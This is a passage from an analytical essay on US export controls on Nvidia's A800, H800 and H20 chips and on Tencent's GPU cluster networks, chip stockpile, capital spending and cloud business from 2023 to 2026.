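Tencent paired the A800 with the older 1.6-terabit version. According to BestHub's *Tencent Star Network*, which summarises another Tencent post, this version cut communication from 35 per cent of training time to 3.7 per cent and made each step 32 per cent shorter. The figures are consistent. If a step originally took 100 seconds, with 65 spent on calculation, and communication fell to 3.7 per cent of the new total, the new step would take 67.5 seconds.

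Judging by the size of the improvement, Tencent's baseline was probably a 100-gigabit network like the one in its A100 cluster. A network sixteen times as fast would cut 35 seconds of communication to about 2.2, or 3.3 per cent of the shorter step. If this inference is right, much of the gain came from replacing a network that was far too slow for large models.

### From Xingmai to Astral

Reports about Xingmai often give the number of GPUs the network is designed to support, not the number of chips Tencent had. In April 2023, Tencent said that number was up to 100,000. In 2024 it upgraded the network to Xingmai 2.0, which supports more than 100,000 GPUs in one cluster, supposedly double the capacity of the 2023 version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent boosts 100,000 GPU-capable AI clusters with network optimization*. This conflicts with Tencent's 2023 figure. The doubling may be relative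 to the 1.6-terabit version, which BestHub says can scale to 64,000 GPUs.

Tencent also claimed that Xingmai 2.0 made communication 60 per cent more efficient and language-model training 20 per cent more efficient. That September it said communication took up 6 per cent of the time on its 1,000-GPU clusters, half the industry's figure, Huanqiu's *腾讯云发布AI infra品牌“腾讯云智算”* (2024) reported. If that holds for H800 clusters and covers all the time GPUs spend waiting for data, even infinitely fast links would have saved only 6 per cent of the clusters' time.

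Meng and colleagues give more detail about what Tencent built, a system they call Astral. They do not name its chips, but its servers each have eight GPUs and 3.2 terabits per second of network bandwidth, like those in the H800 clusters. Tencent began installing Astral in July 2023, a month before the H800 clusters entered beta testing.

In Astral, the first GPU of every server connects to one set of switches, the second GPU to another set, and so on. Each of these parallel networks is called a rail. Data for a GPU on a different rail can first move to that rail over NVLink, inside the server, and then travel over the network. NVLink therefore also carries some of the traffic between servers, though at 200 GB/s it should rarely be the bottleneck for that traffic.

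The design groups 1,024 GPUs into a block, 64 blocks into a pod and eight pods into a cluster, or about 524,000 GPUs in total. By 2025 Tencent had connected 128K GPUs (about 131,000) in two pods. That number is exactly the capacity of two full pods, so it may reflect the size of the network Tencent had built more than the number of GPUs connected to it.

Those GPUs cannot all have been A800s and H800s if the estimates of Tencent's purchases are even roughly right. Meng and colleagues attribute the size of the design partly to the weak computing power of the chips sold to China. That description fits the H20, which replaced the H800, but not the H800 itself.

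The largest training result they report is smaller still, with a Hunyuan mixture-of-experts model on 8,000 GPUs running only 0.6 per cent slower than it would have with perfect scaling. DeepSeek also installed far fewer GPUs than its design allowed. Its network could in theory have connected 16,384, but it installed just over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints".

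At this scale, faults could disrupt training far more than a slow link. In one incident on Astral, a broken PCIe connection in a single machine caused congestion that spread through the network and halved several customers' training speeds. In another, a job on 8,000 GPUs kept freezing without a useful error message. Several dozen engineers spent 26 hours replacing and restarting machines in batches before tracing the problem to an Nvidia driver update.

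## The October 2023 ban and what Tencent's stock was worth

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would no longer use "interconnect bandwidth" to identify restricted chips. Nvidia had designed the A800 and H800 around that criterion, so removing it ended their unlicensed sale to China. BIS based the change on public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of how the 2022 rule had affected national security, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).

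The new text of 3A090 required a licence for any chip that met either of two conditions (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

- **Performance score.** The chip scored 4,800 or more, the same threshold as in 2022.
- **Performance density.** The chip scored 1,600 or more, and its score divided by its area in square millimetres came to 5.92 or more.

BIS also clarified the definition of the score, because exporters had complained that "operation" was undefined. The new formula counts multiply-and-add steps, the basic unit of AI arithmetic, and doubles them because each step contains two operations. An A800 performs 156 trillion of these steps per second at 16 bits, so its score is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as before. The A800 had not needed a licence under the 2022 rules because its links were slow enough, but now its score alone was enough to require one. The H800 scored far higher.

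The density test was meant to stop buyers from getting round the first condition by using a larger number of smaller chips. The A800 would have needed a licence under this test too. The A100's silicon measures 826 square millimetres, and if the A800 uses the same silicon, its density is about 6.0. BIS seems once again to have chosen a threshold that the A100 only just exceeds.

BIS created a second tier below these limits for chips that a well-funded buyer could still use to train large models. Exporters had to notify BIS before selling such chips to China, and BIS then had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a licence. To spare gaming hardware, BIS exempted chips that scored under 4,800 and were not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, was too fast for the exemption, and Nvidia (2023) listed it with the A800 and H800 among the products the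 rule covered.

(In its reply to one public comment, BIS wrote that it was keeping the transfer rate as a criterion. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the revised conditions don't include it.)

### Why BIS changed the test, and when sales stopped

BIS said it had learned from press reports, public comments and US intelligence about chips that fell outside the 2022 rule but offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", a description that fits the A800 and H800 well. Its military concerns were much the same as in 2022, but it now put more weight on large AI models, which it thought could help with targeting, missile guidance, cyberattacks and unmanned combat systems.

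BIS had also read reports of Chinese companies buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, so the new rule applied to any company headquartered in China, wherever it took delivery. Tencent could not avoid the rule by sending chips to a data centre abroad, but it could still rent computing power from someone else's data centre there. BIS wrote that this worried it too, but for the time being it only asked for comments.

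The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but the government brought the date forward to 23 October for Nvidia's data-centre chips with a score of 4,800 or more, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported. From that day Nvidia needed a licence to ship the A800 or H800 to China.

Nvidia gave no reason for the change of date in its filing, and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. The US most likely moved the date because Nvidia was trying to ship 2024 orders early.

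### Lau's claim in November 2023

On 15 November, an analyst asked Tencent's management how the ban would affect its AI plans. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, answered that the company had "one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China among all the players", had been the first to order H800s, and had enough chips to continue developing Hunyuan for "at least a couple more generations" (Li, 2023, *Tencent Says It Has Enough Chips to Develop AI Model*).

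Lau did not say how many chips that was. Other companies made similar statements. The startup 01.AI said it had enough chips for 18 months, and a Morningstar analyst wrote that the video company Kuaishou had stockpiled 10,000 A800s, according to Bloomberg (2023). If Tencent really had tens of thousands of H800s, its stock was far larger than Kuaishou's.

Tencent (2023) gave spending figures on the same call that put a rough upper limit on the number of chips. Operating capital expenditure, which includes servers and GPUs, was 6.6 billion yuan (about $900 million) in the third quarter, more than five times as much as a year earlier. At Epoch AI's prices for the H800, that would buy 26,000 to 36,000 chips if Tencent had bought nothing else. Some outlets reported Omdia's estimate of 50,000 H800s as purchases from a single quarter, which is very hard to reconcile with this spending.

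The cost of 50,000 H800s fits more easily into a full year's spending. Tencent's finance chief, John Lo, expected operating capital expenditure for 2023 to be about 3 to 3.5 per cent of revenue, or between $2.5 billion and $3 billion at the third quarter's rate of revenue. The chips would have taken up roughly 40 to 70 per cent of that. This is a large share for one product, but Tencent said that GPUs and servers drove the increase in its spending.

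Lo added that in 2024 Tencent would spend about the same share of revenue, plus another 1 per cent of revenue if it could get more GPUs. Tencent said it had enough chips for Hunyuan, but it wanted more, and the extra 1 per cent would have been roughly 6 billion yuan, or several hundred million dollars.

These two positions are compatible because a GPU that has trained one generation of Hunyuan can train the next. However, the amount of computing a competitive model needs changes, and so does the share of Tencent's chips occupied by other work.

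A stock of that size would have been ample for training alone. DeepSeek reported that the full training of DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million H800-hours, not counting earlier experiments. Fifty thousand H800s could do that in about 56 hours if they all ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's, and five thousand would need a little over three weeks. Even if Omdia's estimate is several times too high, Lau's claim about a couple of generations was modest.

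Inference demand is harder to plan for because it grows with every user. WeChat and its mainland Chinese version, Weixin, together had 1.3 billion monthly users, and Tencent was also starting to put Hunyuan into its meeting and document software. Lau hoped to move much of the inference to slower chips, keep most of the fast ones for training, and find a Chinese source of training chips.

Lau did expect the ban to hurt Tencent's cloud business, saying it would affect the company's ability to "resell" its chips through cloud services. To rent out more GPUs, a cloud company has to buy more, and Tencent now had a fixed number of H800s to divide between its customers and itself.

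### What Tencent said later

Lau made a very similar claim a year and a half later, telling analysts on 14 May 2025 that Tencent had "a pretty strong stockpile of chips that we acquired previously" (Sun, 2025, *Tencent Touts Enough GPU Stockpile for AI Model Training*). Nikkei Asia's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for “generations”* reported that the company had enough high-end chips to train models "for a few more generations".

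Lau was probably describing a different stock from the one Tencent held in 2023, so this may not mean that the older stock had kept most of its value. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had bought billions of dollars' worth of the slower H20 before the United States required licences for that chip too in April 2025. Tencent's operating capital expenditure in the first quarter of 2025 was 26.4 billion yuan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*. That is four times what it had spent in the third quarter of 2023. Lau did not say which chips were in the stockpile or when Tencent had bought them.

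The November 2023 forecast was never properly tested, because Tencent did not have to train the new generations of Hunyuan it later released only on chips it already owned. The H800s alone might have been enough, but nobody outside the company can tell.

Another reason for Lau's confidence in 2025 was that Tencent could now get very good training results from smaller clusters, as DeepSeek had just done. Earlier that year, Nikkei Asia reports, Tencent had built DeepSeek's technology into several of its products while its own assistant, Yuanbao, was losing ground to rivals. If Omdia's estimate is right, Tencent had bought over twenty times as many H800s in 2023 as DeepSeek used to train V3, so a large stock of chips evidently did not guarantee a leading model.

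The warning about the cloud business proved more accurate. In May 2025 Lau said that Tencent had made renting out GPUs a lower priority, behind advertising and content recommendation, which came first because they earned money immediately, and training language models, which came second. In November 2025 Lau said that when AI chips are scarce "we prioritize internal use instead of renting it out externally". According to Sun in *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*, cloud revenue "would be growing more quickly" without the shortage.

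Lau gave no figure for the lost revenue, and a company has some incentive to blame slow growth on a shortage. But the statement fits what Tencent did. It rented out A800s and H800s only to customers it had approved, and in late 2024 it did not offer H20s for rent, according to Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*. In practice, the stock of chips protected Tencent's own products, while its cloud customers did not get enough.

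### The argument over the 2022 test

Critics of the 2022 rule complain that it let Chinese companies buy chips nearly as good as the banned ones for about a year. Fortune (2023) called this a loophole, and BIS also spoke of closing loopholes when it announced the new rule. BIS largely agreed with the critics when it found that some unrestricted chips were "nearly comparable" for training.

In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, agree that BIS set the bandwidth threshold without properly considering which models people could train on chips below it. But they also think any hardware limit will fail in much the same way, because manufacturers will sell chips just under it and engineers will write software to make up the difference. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that Tencent released in November 2024 and that they rank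 among the best open models of its time.

Gupta and colleagues report that Tencent trained the model on H20s, so their paper is not evidence about what Tencent did with its A800s and H800s. They take this from the description Tencent published with the model. They also searched the published code for clues to the hardware. The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia GPUs, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia has supported since the A100, and a form of RDMA that Nvidia restricts to data-centre chips. These clues rule out AMD chips, older Nvidia chips and gaming cards. An H800 would leave the same traces as an H20, though, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that an A100 or H100 would too.

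The published code may not be a good guide to the original training. Its scripts run on DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training software, but Tencent normally trained its large models with its own Angel-PTM. Tencent may have written the scripts for outsiders who wanted to adapt the finished model. If so, the only evidence for the H20 is Tencent's description.

A more serious problem is that *Whack-a-Chip*, by Gupta and colleagues, rates the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance. The H20 has more memory than a standard H100, which helps with inference and makes it easier to fit a large model. But for the arithmetic that dominates training, ChinaTalk's figure of about 15 per cent of an H800 is much more accurate.

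Nvidia could satisfy the 2022 rule by slowing one kind of link between chips, which skilled engineers could largely work around. To satisfy the 2023 rule, it had to give up about six-sevenths of the chip's calculating speed, which software can't restore. Tencent could still make up for the loss by buying a lot of H20s, and Omdia's estimate that it bought 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 suggests that it did. But H20s need many more servers and much more electricity to do the same amount of computing. Hunyuan-Large therefore shows that a rich company can train a good model under the 2023 rule, but not that the rule was as weak as the 2022 one.

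The officials responsible for the controls defended them by saying they would keep revising them. Alan Estevez, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the agency "will not hesitate to act as appropriate", and Thea Kendler promised to "continue to hone these controls as technology evolves". In its replies to public comments, BIS argued that national security had required it to act quickly in 2022, and that it had issued an interim rule and invited comments so it could fix any problems later. Neither the officials nor the bureau defended the bandwidth condition itself in these statements.

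This defence of the method is partly convincing, because BIS did correct the mistake, and the H800 was on the market for only about seven months after Nvidia announced it. But another of the agency's replies weakens it. BIS said it had decided against delaying the 2022 rule by six months because Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile parts for supercomputers, yet the bandwidth condition gave them about a year to stockpile A800s.

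The slower links were a disadvantage, but probably a small one for a company with Tencent's engineers. Once sales stopped, Tencent could not add H800s as its needs grew or replace those that broke, while American companies moved on to newer chips. This affected its cloud business within two years. It is the best point in favour of the 2022 rule, but it was an effect of the 2023 rule. If BIS had left bandwidth out of the test from the start, the effect would have come sooner and Tencent would have had a smaller stock.

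### Tencent's position in late 2026

By 2026 Tencent was again getting some fast Nvidia chips. In August the Financial Times reported that Tencent and ByteDance had each received 10,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory (Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*). The United States then restricted the rented computing abroad that BIS had worried about in 2023. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Lau said the next version of Hunyuan would now take longer to train. Tencent expected little effect on its cloud business, which mostly runs inference and can use Chinese chips for it (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese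 chips*).

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, a source told Reuters. It is now considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, according to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Huawei is likely to remain the largest of these suppliers, and the Tencent-backed chipmaker Enflame may also get more orders. Tencent has not settled the amounts and may struggle to spend the money because Chinese chipmakers cannot meet demand.
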